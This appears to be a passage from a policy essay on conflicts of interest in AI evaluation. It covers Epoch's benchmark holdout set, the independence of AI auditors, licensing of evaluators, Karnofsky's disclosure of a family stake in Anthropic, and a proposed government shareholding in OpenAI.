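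After the criticism, Epoch acknowledged its mistake and promised to be more open with contributors about funding and access to data. It also arranged for OpenAI not to receive the solutions to 50 problems. Epoch can compare a model's score on this holdout set with its score on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has.

The comparison can detect only fairly serious cheating. Suppose a model can solve 25 percent of the problems without having trained on the answers, and Epoch tests it on 250 problems that OpenAI has solutions to and 50 that it doesn't. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a gap of up to 13 points. A developer that raised its score from 25 to 33 percent by training on the answers might escape detection.

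Epoch also tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, and it solved about 10 percent of the problems. This result does not show that OpenAI cheated in December 2024, because the released model was different and OpenAI had probably given the earlier one more computing power. But readers now had a result from someone other than OpenAI. The disclosure came too late for the people who had the most reason to want it, but it changed Epoch's practices and prompted useful checks, which is a better outcome than in most of these cases.

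### Rules for paid auditors

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large AI developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. How much protection this gives depends on what "independent" covers. Auditors barred from owning shares in a developer would still depend on its fees, and a rule that covered only the audit firm would not apply to an engineer there who hopes to work for the developer.

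AI audit firms will find it harder than accounting firms do to avoid depending on individual clients' fees, because so few AI companies are large enough for the law to cover. An accounting firm with 500 similar clients can lose one with little effect on its income. Suppose an AI audit firm has five clients, each paying $4 million a year, and costs of $18 million, leaving a profit of $2 million. If one client leaves after a critical audit and the firm cannot cut its costs quickly, it loses $2 million a year. Disclosing the fees would reveal this vulnerability but not reduce it. Gujarat's central pool for paying auditors addressed the same problem by taking the choice of auditor away from the client.

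Accounting also has a regulator that can act on what it learns. Auditors of US listed companies must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their work and can bar them. Anthropic has proposed much lighter controls for AI. Evaluators would need no license under a draft federal bill that the company circulated in Congress and that Politico published in October 2026.

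There are reasonable arguments against licensing evaluators. The field is young, there is no agreement on what an evaluator should know, and licensing might shut out university researchers while protecting a few established firms. But a licensing body can require every evaluator to report its clients and investors, and can stop one from working if it conceals them. Without such a body, a bill would have to give those powers to someone else, or an evaluator that broke the independence rules might lose only its reputation.

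Anthropic's draft also came from a company whose models the evaluators would assess. Congress knows this and can discount the proposal accordingly. It could do better by asking smaller evaluators and researchers without ties to developers what rules they would want, since lighter rules might suit them too. Germer's proposal for the FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach to Anthropic's draft, but it would need the same details about fees, shares and future jobs.

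### Holden Karnofsky's voluntary disclosure

Some people disclose more than any rule requires. In early 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, was considering work on safety standards for AI companies. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founder. He said publicly that she owned shares in Anthropic, that she had pledged to donate 80 percent of them, and that the pledge was not legally binding. She had also worked at OpenAI and had made no such pledge for her shares there.

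Karnofsky gave more useful detail than Sacks's filings in one respect, because readers could see how much of the interest might remain. A pledge of that size can still leave a very large stake. Someone who owned 1 percent of a $1.5 trillion company and gave away 80 percent of the shares would have $3 billion left. They might also care a great deal how much their chosen charities received. If Karnofsky had been a US official, section 208 would have treated his wife's shares as his own.

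He said he often opened meetings by mentioning the conflict if he was not sure everyone knew about it. This was considerate, but the lottery experiments suggest that a note from the organiser beforehand would have put less pressure on the others to agree with him.

More importantly, Karnofsky said he might only advise, without formal powers, or might decide that the conflict ruled out work on standards altogether. He also pointed out that employees of AI companies, whose conflicts were more direct, would contribute to the same discussions and could not all be excluded. That is a good argument for hearing from people with conflicts, and he did not use it to claim a vote. Along with disclosing his conflict, he was willing to accept a limited form of recusal, but he was not obliged to follow through and nobody else was responsible for deciding his role. He joined Anthropic in 2025, which made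 his interest in the company plain.

### If the government owned shares

The US government could itself acquire a stake in AI developers. The State of AI's *Sam Altman's $42 Billion Offer to Make Washington Stop Asking Questions* (2026), a critical commentary, cites a July 2 Financial Times report that OpenAI had offered the government 5 percent of the company. Sam Altman presented the idea to Trump and two cabinet secretaries. Under the proposal, other leading developers would contribute the same share to a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays oil dividends to the state's residents. Anthropic, Google and Meta had not agreed to take part.

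At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, the stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion. If regulators delayed a model and the company lost 5 percent of its value, the public fund would lose about $2.1 billion. According to the same commentary, the government had already delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 days before, and in June it had ordered Anthropic to disable its newest models until it was satisfied that they were secure.

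Officials would not report this conflict on an ethics form, because they would not own the shares personally. Even though everyone would know the size of the stake, the regulator would still have to choose between protecting the public and protecting the value of the public's investment. The commentary argues that companies would suffer too, since a developer that passed a government safety review could no longer show that the reviewer had nothing to gain.

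The objection that owning shares would compromise the government as a regulator is less decisive than it seems, because the federal government already takes 21 percent of companies' taxable profits. That gives it a larger financial interest in a profitable AI developer than a 5 percent shareholding would, and few people think it is unfit to regulate companies as a result. But unlike a tax, which applies to every company, a shareholding ties the government to particular ones. If only OpenAI contributed shares, a decision that held back Anthropic could raise the value of the government's investment. Share prices also respond to a delay at once, and a fund that paid yearly dividends would give voters a direct reason to complain about it.

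Politicians from different camps are drawn to public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take 50 percent of AI companies. Nusca (2026) reports in *Fortune Tech* that Trump has suggested Americans could become partners in the companies and would like AI better as a result. Sacks, by contrast, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun.

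Congress would probably have to approve the OpenAI arrangement, so legislators can weigh the conflict before it exists. They could put the shares under a manager who has no contact with safety regulators and give the fund no voting rights, but the regulators would still know what the government owned. A tax on AI profits would share the gains without favouring any one developer. A public fund that bought the whole stock market would also reduce the conflict, since a fall in one developer's value would matter much less to it.
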